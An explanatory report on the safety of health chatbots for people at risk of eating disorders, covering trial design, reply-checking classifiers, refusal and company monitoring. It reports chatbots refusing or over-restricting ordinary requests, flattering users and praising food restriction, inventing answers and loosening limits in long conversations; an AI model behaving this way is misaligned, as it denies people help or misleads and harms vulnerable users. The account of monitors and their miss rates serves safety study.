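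The trial also shows that harmful advice would probably influence people. A separate model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant saw it, and if a reply looked harmful, blocked it and made GPT-4o write another. Without this filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing GPT-4o to emphasise safety did not measurably reduce the number of such replies. The filter was ethically necessary, but because of it the trial could not measure how harmful advice affects the people who receive it.

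### Who took part, and for how long

The diabetes trial excluded anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder, a major psychiatric disorder, or alcohol or substance abuse. ED ESSI's trial was for people with eating disorders but excluded those whose doctors considered them at high medical or psychiatric risk. Of the 43 studies in Fu and colleagues' review, 36 recruited people from non-clinical groups. These are reasonable ways to protect participants, but the results may not apply to a public website or app with no such screening.

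Trials that exclude people with a diagnosed eating disorder can still include some who have one, because many eating disorders go undiagnosed. But there are too few of these people in a trial to study separately. If 2% of users had an undiagnosed eating disorder and the chatbot made it worse in 5% of them, the overall rate of harm would be one in 1,000. A group of 184 would contain about four people with an undiagnosed disorder, and the chatbot would probably not make any of them worse.

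The exclusions also affect what trials can show about individual features. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151 people from the Sweetch group, who most often found weight tracking, activity tracking and the scale helpful. That makes sense for people who were overweight and at risk of diabetes. But Tessa also recommended regular weighing to people with eating disorders, and approval from people without such a disorder is not evidence that it is safe for those who have one.

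Most trials were also short compared with how people use assistants. In the trials Fu and colleagues reviewed, the most common design had participants use the chatbot once. The table compares the four studies described above.

| Study | Who was missing | Length of follow-up | Information about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetch | People with diagnosed eating, substance or major psychiatric disorders | 12 months | Two planned checks for adverse events |
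| ED ESSI | People at high medical or psychiatric risk | 3 months | No adverse events; one accidental risk alert |
| JEM | Users who did not complete a survey | Minutes, for mood | No adverse events reported by users |
| GPT-4o advice | No clinical group recruited | 2–3 weeks | Symptoms of depression and anxiety; potentially harmful replies counted and blocked |

Praise that strengthens a harmful habit could take weeks or months to show its effects, so a 20-minute conversation or one session with a scripted chatbot is a poor test for it. The Sweetch trial was long enough, but it tested a product that could not hold a conversation.

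Even a long trial may not test the same version of a product throughout. Tessa was upgraded after its trial, but Sweetch's manufacturer could update the app during its trial, and at some point in the trial replaced users' own ratings of their meals with detailed meal logging. Any harm from detailed logging would have had less time to appear, and in fewer people.

### Whether anyone looked for harm

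An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers record all of them because they often can't tell what caused a particular event. If one group has clearly more events than the other, the treatment is a likely explanation.

Trials can detect harm only if someone checks for it. Fu and colleagues sorted everything the 43 studies measured into five areas, none of which is safety: technical performance, usability, engagement, behaviour change and cost. They propose combining such measures into a single score for each chatbot, but a chatbot could then score very well even if nobody had checked whether it hurt its users. Of the 38 studies of LLM chatbots in Zhao and colleagues' review, only 16 fully described any safety or oversight mechanism.

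For JEM, "no adverse events" means that no user reported one. The survey covered satisfaction, ease of use and plans to seek help, but had no question about harm. Users could have mentioned harm in an optional comment, which 28 people wrote. JEM's users were anonymous, so the researchers could not contact them later. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure eating disorder symptoms or assess all safety outcomes. ED ESSI's clean record is stronger evidence of safety, because its researchers measured symptoms three times and could follow up the one alert.

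Waiting for complaints is especially unreliable with eating disorders, since some people see restricting food as an achievement and would not report it as a harm. A weight-loss trial may even count it as a success. Someone in the Sweetch trial who lost 5% of their weight by developing dangerous eating habits would have met the trial's goal. The protocol scheduled two checks for adverse events, a wellbeing questionnaire and a short diet questionnaire, but it doesn't list one on eating disorder symptoms. Abusamaan and colleagues did not expect serious adverse events, because the programme encouraged only exercise, healthy eating and weight loss. That expectation is reasonable for the people they recruited, but much less so for the general public.

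### The rule of three

Even a trial that looks carefully for harm can be too small to find it, just as a small test can miss rare bad replies. Suppose that each user has the same chance p of some harm. The chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

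This shortcut is called the rule of three. Abusamaan and colleagues planned for 184 people in each group. If nobody in a group that size suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/184, or about 1.6%. For the 30 people who used ED ESSI, the upper limit would be about 10%.

If a harm affects one user in 1,000, there is an 83% chance that none of 184 people would experience it. Among a million users, it would affect about 1,000. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

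A single case would also not show that the chatbot was responsible, unless the harm was very unusual. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6–8% of people in each group, including the group that had only talked about hobbies, had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. Without the hobby group, someone might have blamed GPT-4o's advice for all the other cases.

The similar rates are good evidence against a large effect. But the hobby group had only about 240 people at the follow-up, so an increase of three percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. If 7% of people get worse anyway, detecting one extra case per 1,000 would take about a million people in each group. This assumes the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. No trial of a chatbot will be that large, so researchers will have to look for harms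 this rare in other ways, such as monitoring products after release or running trials among people at higher risk, in whom the harm should be more common.

The rule of three also assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who will use the product. If a trial excludes everyone with anorexia, the rule cannot put an upper limit on the risk to them.

### What satisfaction scores can tell us

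Developers can collect satisfaction scores from far more people than any trial includes, but the scores are a poor substitute for measuring health. In the diabetes trial, the app's users were much less satisfied than the people who had human coaches, even though the two groups reached the goal equally often. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that human coaching scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire. The app's best score was lower than human coaching's worst, and 46.5% of its users would have preferred a human coach.

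Scores can also be misleadingly high because people who dislike a chatbot may leave before anyone asks for their opinion. JEM had about 8,200 sessions during the survey periods, and 230 people completed the main survey. Between 25% and 30% of people who started a survey about one of the exercises did not finish it. The researchers analysed only completed surveys, so answers would be missing from anyone who closed the window because an exercise upset them.

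Average ratings also hide harm to a few people, even when everyone answers. If 99% of users gave a chatbot 80 out of 100 and the 1% it harmed gave it zero, the average would still be 79.2.

People harmed by a chatbot may not give it low scores. WellnessBot's users rated it highly although it had praised some of them for restricting their food. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who followed advice were more likely to report that it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. People also followed advice more often when the model flattered them more, though this finding was exploratory and may not be causal. If it is causal, users will be most likely to act on bad advice when it comes with the kind of reply they enjoy.

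## Which design choices reduce the harm?

Most ways of making a health chatbot safer also have drawbacks. For example, a script prevents the chatbot from inventing a diet but also from adapting to an unexpected message. Some safeguards were part of chatbots that people used for days or weeks, but researchers have only proposed others or tested them on written examples. Even the studies with users often provide little evidence about safety, because they mainly measured whether people liked the chatbot or intended to change their habits.

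### Scripted replies

A scripted chatbot can't generate its own diet advice, because people write its responses in advance. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues scripted their chatbot for this reason, as they describe in *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (2025). The chatbot was designed for Australians waiting for eating disorder treatment and is apparently the one they later tested as ED ESSI. Seven psychologists and ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder advised them over about a year. Both groups strongly supported the script, and some participants cited the diet advice given by the chatbot Tessa.

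One psychologist thought a chatbot could probably assess risk, but asked what it would do if it found that a user was at risk. In the final prototype, the chatbot gives crisis contacts or ends the session. If it ends the session, it directs the user to the nearest emergency department and alerts their doctor. That works for a clinic's patients, whose doctors are known, but a general-purpose assistant usually has nobody to alert.

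The hardest part to script was an exercise in which therapist and patient draw a diagram of how the patient's symptoms keep each other going. The designers settled for templates that users fill in. Scripted replies can also praise the wrong thing, as Tessa's did until its developers rewrote them. ED ESSI's small trial is better evidence of safety than the participants' approval, which is weak evidence because they had already recovered and were talking to the chatbot's designers.

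### A narrow role

Developers who want generated replies can still limit the subjects a chatbot discusses. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built RecoveryTeller on the same software as WellnessBot, the chatbot that had praised some women for restricting their food. RecoveryTeller's instructions ruled out diagnoses, meal plans, weight-loss advice, body measurements and comparisons with other people's bodies. The instructions also gave it the character of someone who had recovered from an eating disorder.

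Twenty-six women with eating disorders used RecoveryTeller and WellnessBot for ten days each. (The earlier WellnessBot study had the same number of women and the same mix of diagnoses, so the two groups may overlap.) Some wanted detailed accounts of disordered eating, and Choi and colleagues report that the instructions kept RecoveryTeller from including triggering details such as numbers. The instructions worked less well when the subject was weight. When one woman asked whether it still dieted, RecoveryTeller advised her to focus on health instead, but then called a balanced diet and moderate exercise "true healthy weight loss". It gave her no plan or number, but still presented weight loss as the goal.

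RecoveryTeller's invented past had drawbacks. Eighteen women felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller and only two with WellnessBot, but one woman said that hearing from someone already recovered made her own recovery feel more distant. Many assumed RecoveryTeller's stories drew on real people's experiences, although the researchers had told them the recovery was simulated. A chatbot can keep to a narrow role without an invented past. The study compared the two characters, so it can't show how much harm the limits on subject matter prevented.

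### Screening at the start

A developer could ask every new user a few questions to screen for a possible eating disorder. The screen's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag.

As an illustration, suppose 100,000 people come to a chatbot for help losing weight. 8% of them have an eating disorder, and the screen for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

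| | Eating disorder | No eating disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,400 | 9,200 | 15,600 |
| Not flagged | 1,600 | 82,800 | 84,400 |
| Total | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

The screen finds 6,400 of the 8,000 people with an eating disorder and misses 1,600. It also wrongly flags 9,200 people, so only 41% of those it flags have an eating disorder. If 2% of users were affected, that share would fall to 14%, because there would be fewer cases to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake.

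Asking flagged users a second set of questions would reduce false alarms. If the second set were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first set's, the number of people wrongly flagged would fall from 9,200 to 920. But the number of missed cases would rise from 1,600 to 2,880, because the second set would miss some affected people whom the first had flagged.

Sensitivity also varies by illness. Chan and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 55% for purging disorder, and at that rate the first screen would miss 3,600 of 8,000 affected people. It would miss more if people hid their symptoms to get the diet they wanted, and it couldn't detect illness that began after sign-up.

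The consequences depend on what the chatbot does with the result. If it turned away everyone it flagged, it would deny help to 9,200 people without an eating disorder and still give ordinary diet advice to 1,600 people with one. If a flag instead led to a follow-up question and replies without calorie targets, a false alarm would do the user very little harm. The chatbot would still need to be somewhat careful with the people it hadn't flagged.

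### Asking before advising

A chatbot can also ask about the user's circumstances when the answer to a request depends on them. If someone wants a stricter diet, it could ask what prompted this and whether they have ever struggled with eating.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) shows how much a user's earlier chats can matter when judging risk. It scored the safety of real conversations from four countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with and without what the user had revealed in those chats. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk on their own became high-risk when this information was included. Only 6% to 10% of the conversations first scored as high-risk became low-risk.

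Models also give safer advice when they know the user's background. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found this in all eight models it tested, which process both images and text. Without the background, the models tended to use stock phrases such as "consult a professional", and none reliably inferred a hidden vulnerability.

But a few facts about the user may not be enough to make a chatbot's advice safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) added one, three or five such facts to requests for health and financial advice, choosing either those users said they would be likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, which is still no better than "moderately safe".

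Some questions could make replies worse. Wang and colleagues found that models were much less cautious with users who gave a high body mass index, so a chatbot that asked for height and weight might protect heavier people less. The models also did better with women than with men, and with white users than with Black or Asian users, though these gaps were smaller, generally under five points out of 100. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, replies became safer in six of the seven risk categories but worse in the one for narrow views of the illness, where the models did not correct users' misconceptions about who gets ill.

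The details a chatbot remembers about a user can also make a dangerous request look reasonable, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) points out. For example, a chatbot that has stored a user's interest in competitive sport might treat a request for an extreme diet as part of normal training.

Asking users about an illness works only if they recognise it and are willing to disclose it. Asking what they hope the diet will do for them may therefore reveal more than asking about diagnoses. The user has to send one extra message, which is reasonable before a diet plan but would be irritating before a soup recipe.

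### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing relies mainly on questions, which should keep a chatbot from offering a plan too early. Bak and colleagues tested the approach with CounselLLM, their chatbot for people who are undecided about changing their diet.

The researchers first compared five versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, adding one component at a time: a counsellor's role, knowledge of counselling and diet, the stages of change, and finally 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. Each version replied to 27 short messages about problems such as eating too much sugar or having no time to cook. They counted how often the replies encouraged people to consider how their habits fitted the kind of person they wanted to be.

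The excerpts made the biggest difference. The model linked better habits to the person's self-image an average of 0.37 times per reply with instructions alone and 1.52 times with the excerpts. The full version used open questions and reflections about as often as two experienced counsellors who answered the same messages, but it used more affirmations. Bak and colleagues suggest that the extra affirmations reflect ethical choices in how developers design AI, but they could equally reflect the usual tendency of chatbots to flatter.

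The second study recruited 26 adults who intended to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. The paper gives demographic details for 24 of them. Each person talked to CounselLLM and to the unmodified model for about ten minutes, in varying order. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. The ratings rose after both conversations, but significantly more after CounselLLM. Knowledge about diet and beliefs about its risks and benefits didn't change significantly.

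The transcripts fit this result. In the last third of the CounselLLM conversations, the researchers counted 19 statements of commitment and none of resistance to change. In the same part of the conversations with the unmodified model, they counted 20 statements of resistance.

This is fairly good evidence that the method strengthens intentions for a few minutes, but not that it is safe. The study didn't follow up what people ate, and it listed poor English and lack of internet access as reasons for exclusion, but not eating disorders. One participant said that CounselLLM had asked how their "sugar addiction" fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, which they found uncomfortable but useful. The same question could deepen the shame of someone with bulimia, who may already judge herself by what she eats.

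Motivational interviewing builds commitment to a goal, so it can also build commitment to a harmful one. A chatbot that uses it needs to check whether the goal is harmful before asking the user for reasons to pursue it.

### Bloom's coach, and what it praises

Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford University, combines several of these choices. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the app's design, safety tests and a field study. The app's coach is a cartoon bee called Beebo, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and follows Active Choices, a Stanford counselling programme that people usually receive by phone.

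Beebo first asks about the user's motives, past experience, obstacles and preferences. It then proposes a plan for the week, such as a 20-minute walk on three mornings, and asks for feedback. One prompt keeps the conversation on the programme's current topic. Another selects a technique from motivational interviewing, such as an open question or an affirmation, and then a third generates the reply. After each conversation, the software stores a summary.

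If the plan looks too ambitious, Beebo suggests something easier. At the weekly check-in, Beebo praises a user who has completed the plan and asks what helped. It then discusses a gentle increase in aerobic exercise only if the user is still below recommended levels. Someone who already meets the guidelines can maintain their activity or, if appropriate, add strength or flexibility exercises. If the user missed activities, Beebo goes back to their reasons and obstacles and may suggest a smaller plan.

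Bloom rewards users for completing activities rather than for losing weight. A flower grows on their phone as they work through the week's plan, and notifications also celebrate rest days. This should be safer than praising weight loss, which can be a symptom of illness and which people can't fully control. It also avoids a pattern that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues identified among harmful replies in their simulated conversations, where the chatbot celebrated users for avoiding meals.

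Praising effort is safe only if the effort itself is safe. WellnessBot was praising effort when it praised holding back from eating. Bloom might make a similar mistake with compulsive exercise, since it logs workouts outside the plan as "bonus" activities. A safer coach would stop congratulating people once their exercise exceeded a sensible limit and ask about it instead. Bloom's study wasn't designed to compare praise for effort with praise for weight.

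### Checking replies before users see them

Bloom also runs a separate check on every message Beebo writes. To decide what the check should look for, Jörke and colleagues drafted a list of harms and interviewed four experts about it: a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, someone who had worked on red-teaming for mental health chatbots, a former health coach, and someone who had trained coaches for clinical trials. The experts described risky situations from practice and how a chatbot should behave in them. The researchers call this red-teaming, though they interviewed experts rather than trying to break the chatbot.

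The final list has five categories:

- bodily harm or overexertion
- body image and eating disorders
- other mental health concerns
- motivation based on guilt or a lack of self-worth
- inaccurate advice, or advice outside the coach's role

The category for eating disorders covers unhealthy weight-loss goals and exercise for appearance, even if the user doesn't mention an illness. For each category, a classifier labels Beebo's message as harmful or safe and explains why. If any classifier labels it harmful, another prompt rewrites the message before the user sees it.

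Jörke and colleagues used 600 examples to develop and test this system, each made up of a user's message, a reply and a label. Half the examples in each category were harmful. They wrote 100 to put in the classifiers' instructions and used another 400, mostly rewritten from a model's drafts, to adjust those instructions. Ten outside researchers then wrote ten examples each for the final test. Jörke and colleagues decided that the outside researchers had wrongly labelled seven harmful replies as safe, and reported results with and without correcting those labels.

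| Examples | Share of harmful replies flagged | Share of flagged replies that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 400 used for adjustment | 98% | 89% |
| 100 from outsiders, original labels | 96% | 78% |
| 100 from outsiders, corrected labels | 97% | 90% |

The outsiders' examples are the fairer test because the researchers had tuned the classifiers on the other set. Of the individual classifiers, the one for body image and eating disorders was the weakest on the 400 examples, missing about 11% of the harmful replies in its category. It caught all ten such replies in the outsiders' original set, but that is a small sample.

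In real use, far fewer than half of a coach's replies should be harmful, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. The first row implies that the check wrongly flagged about 12% of safe replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful, the check would catch 98 of them but also rewrite about 1,200 safe ones. It could rewrite fewer safe replies in practice, because the researchers deliberately made many of the test examples hard to classify.

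Rewriting seemed to work well. After the researchers ran all the harmful replies through the rewriting step, the classifiers still flagged only about 1% of those in the larger set as harmful, and even fewer of the outsiders' examples. But the same classifiers select which replies Bloom rewrites, so any type of harm they miss would count as fixed. They also label each message separately, so they are poor at catching harm that builds up over many acceptable replies, such as repeated reassurance.

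A separate filter that checks the model's replies may be more dependable than instructions to the model. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of GPT-4o's advice, a filter blocked potentially harmful replies, but telling the model to emphasise safety made no measurable difference.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a check that also considers who is asking. It would build a profile of the user from their conversations, then allow the request with limits, refuse it but offer an alternative, or refuse it outright. Offering an alternative could suit diet requests well. However, a mistake in the profile would affect every later decision, and the profile would contain sensitive health information.

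### Four weeks with Bloom

In May and June 2025, Jörke and colleagues ran a randomised field study that enrolled 56 people. Two dropped out in the first week, leaving 26 with Bloom and 28 with a version without a language model. The second group had the same weekly plans, activity tracking, garden and notifications, but chose activities from menus and got template messages. All participants owned an Apple Watch, were not very active and were at least considering more exercise.

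Both groups were much more active during the study than in the three months before it. On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps and exercised for 13 more minutes each day. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with Bloom and from 41% to 71% without the language model. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the participants volunteered for the study and were paid.

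The study found no clear evidence that the chatbot increased activity more than the comparison did. The comparison group's average gain was slightly larger on all four measures from the watches, while the Bloom group's activity was better sustained over the four weeks. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study would have needed hundreds of participants to detect a small one.

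Attitudes differed more between the groups. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Bloom and by 0.8 without the chatbot. In interviews, Bloom's users more often described being kinder to themselves about missed workouts and counting everyday activities such as gardening as exercise. This could be a safety benefit for people who exercise out of guilt. But the researchers did no significance tests on the many survey questions, so these differences are only suggestive.

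Some participants found Beebo too cautious. One said it told them to see a doctor whenever they mentioned not feeling well, a response the researchers attribute to the safety filters. Another called it overprotective because it kept offering to reduce the plan, and a third complained that it never pushed them to do more. Beebo also sometimes made up answers about how the app worked. Bloom's users spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group, which could mean they found it useful or some were starting to rely on it.

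The study can't show whether the safeguards prevented harm. Everyone who had the chatbot also had the filters, so there was no group using the chatbot without them for comparison. The listed surveys covered activity, motivation and ease of use, but not symptoms of eating disorders. Even if none of the 26 users had suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could have been as high as about 11%.

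### Training against sycophancy

Developers could weaken a model's tendency to flatter by changing which replies get a high reward in training, whereas the other safeguards mostly work around that tendency. In the earlier example of a user who was proud of skipping a meal, the reward for praise was 0.4 higher than the reward for a gentle question, so training raised the share of praise from 50% to 88%. If developers subtracted 0.4 from the reward for praise, the two replies would score the same and the share would stay at 50%. If they subtracted 0.8, it would fall to 12%.

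It is hard to know when to penalise praise. Penalising all of it would also discourage a chatbot from congratulating someone with anorexia on finishing a meal, and might make it argue with users who are right. To penalise only praise for harmful behaviour, developers need raters or a model that can recognise a skipped meal as a possible symptom. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training may not be enough either.

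Reward models' scores can even fail to match what users like. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the six reward models tested undervalued such replies, and nine leading language models rarely gave them. Training on those rewards would teach a chatbot to avoid a kind of reply that people prefer. The study did not measure whether the replies kept anyone safe, so higher rewards for them would still need testing in conversations about food.

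### The dispute over refusal

Refusal is the simplest way to block unsafe advice. It needs no judgement about how to phrase a reply, and if the chatbot never gives a calorie target, a user can't turn it into a rule. Pucci and colleagues deliberately included requests for which eating disorder clinicians would consider any compliant answer unsafe, and hardly anyone would argue that a chatbot should help with those.

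The disagreement is about ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues argue that indiscriminately refusing questions about food, exercise or appearance could make normal concerns seem like signs of illness and deny people useful guidance. People in recovery could lose the most, because they have to plan and eat regular meals, often including foods they fear. If a chatbot stops helping as soon as they mention their illness, they may learn to leave it out next time, and the chatbot will then answer without the most important information.

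Refusal may also send people to worse sources, such as forums that promote anorexia. In the RecoveryTeller study, one user said that explicit posts in online communities had helped her feel less alone, and that she would have talked to the chatbot more if it had shared more concrete experiences. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many people look elsewhere after a refusal or what they find. Defenders of refusal could also argue that a chatbot's answer is more dangerous than a forum post because it is personal and sounds authoritative.

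A chatbot has options besides answering the question or ending the conversation, though much of the dispute assumes it must do one or the other. Suppose a user writes, "I'm recovering from anorexia. How many calories should I eat tomorrow?" The table gives three possible replies, written for illustration.

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that. Please contact a doctor or an eating disorder helpline." |
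| Warning followed by advice | "I'm not a doctor, so please check this with your dietitian. Here's a target for tomorrow and a menu that meets it." The figure and the menu follow. |
| Supportive redirection | "It sounds like tomorrow's meals are worrying you. I won't give you a number, because your dietitian knows what you need and I don't. Which meal feels hardest, and what would make it easier to eat?" |

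The bare refusal gives her no number to fix on, but it leaves her alone with the worry and may suggest that food is too dangerous to discuss. The second reply refuses only in part, and she still gets the target. The third reply also withholds the number, but it explains why, points her back to her treatment, and turns to what she needs in order to eat.

Researchers differ in how they grade bare refusals. Pucci and colleagues' clinician counted them as safe, whereas Wang and colleagues left them out of their safety score and gave full marks only to replies that engaged with the request without adding risk.

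Supportive redirection resembles what clinicians do when patients ask about calories, but it has limits. The user may find it evasive and keep asking for the number. If she has no dietitian, the chatbot should offer to help her find one. If she mentions fainting or chest pain, she needs urgent medical care before a conversation about meals. When someone asks the same question without mentioning an illness, it makes more sense to ask first why they want the number, since withholding it would frustrate many healthy people.

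Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred replies similar to the third one, which offer something useful but leave out the risky detail. The paper calls this "partial compliance", which differs from partial refusal, where the risky detail stays in. But the participants rated replies to many kinds of request, and their preferences can't show which reply would help someone with anorexia eat the next day.

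### What users have tried

None of the user studies described here compared how many people were harmed by otherwise identical chatbots with and without one of these safeguards. The table separates the choices that users have tried from those that researchers have tested without users or only proposed.

| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Tried by users** | | |
| Scripted replies | Small randomised trial of ED ESSI | Can't adapt to unexpected messages |
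| Narrow role | RecoveryTeller, used by 26 women for ten days | Leaves some requests unanswered |
| Motivational interviewing | CounselLLM for about ten minutes; Bloom for four weeks | Can build commitment to a harmful goal |
| Praise for effort | One part of Bloom | Can reward overtraining |
| Separate checks on replies | One part of Bloom; accuracy measured on written examples | Makes some safe replies too cautious |
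| **Not yet tried by users, or only proposed** | | |
| Screening to adjust a chatbot's replies | Illustrative arithmetic | Misses some people and wrongly flags others |
| Asking about vulnerability before diet advice | Tests that gave models or graders the facts | Depends on honest answers |
| Checks based on a user profile | Proposed in *PSG-Agent* | Requires sensitive data |
| Training against sycophancy in diet conversations | Theory and tests on other subjects | May discourage deserved praise |
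| Supportive redirection for eating disorders | Clinical practice; ratings of similar replies | Can seem evasive |

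## How are released chatbots monitored, and who must act on what is found?

Companies watch released chatbots most closely for signs of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic and OpenAI say they detect these conversations automatically and refer users to crisis services, and OpenAI also has staff review some cases. For disordered eating, the two companies mainly describe training, tests and written instructions to the model. Similarly, several American states require companies to plan for suicidal users, but a general-purpose assistant can give diet advice anywhere in the country without any regulator's approval.

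### From a warning sign to a correction

If someone on Claude's website says they want to hurt themselves, a classifier, a small model that scans conversations, should detect this and trigger a banner offering a helpline or a chat with a trained person. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a checked list of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Claude is also trained and given written instructions to respond with sympathy and encourage the person to seek human support. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend or writes fiction about suicide. Many people who are in no danger will therefore see the banner, but this does them little harm.

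OpenAI can also stop a reply before the user sees it. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its software automatically blocks replies that classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. The company admitted that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

ChatGPT users can name an adult as a trusted contact, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring finds a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, and OpenAI sends the contact a brief message only if the reviewers think the concern may be serious. If a user threatens someone else, reviewers can ban the account and, if the danger is imminent, refer the case to the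 police. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

The last step is to correct the system itself. When Anthropic finds harmful replies, it can change the reward model used in training or revise the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model processes before each conversation. Revising the prompt is much quicker. For example, Anthropic uses the system prompt to instruct Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders' helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association's, which has closed, and to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating.

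That instruction changes the chatbot's reply, but the other steps are mostly missing for disordered eating. Anthropic's banner and OpenAI's trusted contacts are for suicide and self-harm. Disordered eating is also harder to detect, because a request for a diet, unlike a wish to die, usually isn't a warning sign. The resulting false alarms would be a good reason not to alert someone's family, but a weaker reason not to give a gentler reply or an optional link to a helpline.

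Partnership on AI (2026), a coalition of companies, charities and researchers, warns that companies' chatbots detect and respond to mental health risks in different and often opaque ways. It wants shared guidance for the industry, starting with suicide and self-harm.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic's test for disordered eating uses single risky requests in seven languages, such as asking for a calorie target below safe levels. The table gives the share of replies that did not help with the harmful request, with and without the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website.

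| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.7% | 99.4% |

The prompt, a few paragraphs of instructions, cut Fable 5.1's failures from about 43 requests in 1,000 to about 6. The model refused none of the harmless questions about food, treatment and body image, with or without the prompt. A diet app built on the same model without the prompt might fail at a rate closer to 43 in 1,000.

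Because the requests are so explicit, the percentages don't show how often users with an eating disorder get harmful advice. Anthropic also doesn't publish a rate for longer conversations about disordered eating, which its policy experts review but don't score.

Those reviews reveal problems that a percentage would hide. Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate calorie figures for users who described restricting their food, mostly to try to persuade them to eat more, but this gave them a number to fixate on. The later Claude Opus 5.5 gave shorter, warmer replies and was less likely to introduce figures such as an estimated body mass index. However, it was more likely to judge photographs of users' bodies, for instance by commenting on whether someone's waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic (2026) reports that the system prompt reduced this behaviour on its website.

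In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in the month it was published, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

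The same announcement reports a test of an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model gave the intended kind of reply in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who helped to judge replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points between models may mean little.

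OpenAI gave no figure for disordered eating. It could presumably estimate one in the same way, but the result could vary many times over depending on whether it included everyone who skips meals or only people who describe an illness. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably, even for suicidal intent.

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app list eating disorders under self-harm and prohibit instructions for either. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's general safety results with those of an earlier model but gives no separate figure for disordered eating, so outsiders can't tell how well Gemini follows this part of the policy.

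### Young users

Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to confirm that they are 18 or older when they open an account. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A teenager who lies about their age when signing up and never mentions their real age in a conversation could easily escape this classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

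OpenAI allows teenagers to use its chatbot and gives them extra protection. Its rules for users under 18 call for particular care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI first applied such protections to people who gave their age when signing up and to accounts with parental controls. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that in January the company began using software to predict which other accounts belong to minors. Under OpenAI's plan for youth safety in Europe, European users were to get this later.

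Age-prediction software can mistake a 15-year-old for an adult, so that she gets the adult version's diet advice. It can also mistake an adult for a teenager, and he may then find the chatbot overcautious. Giving everyone the more careful replies about dieting would avoid the first problem, but it would also restrict many adults who don't need that caution.

### Long conversations

The companies have also found that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot correctly recommends a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its safety rules. Anthropic found related faults in its tests of Fable 5.1, which sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

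One cause is that a language model writes each reply to fit everything that came before, including its own earlier replies. If it praised a strict diet ten messages ago, it is more likely to praise it again. Anthropic tested this by having newer Claude models continue real conversations that older ones had begun, so that the new model treated the old replies as its own. In conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

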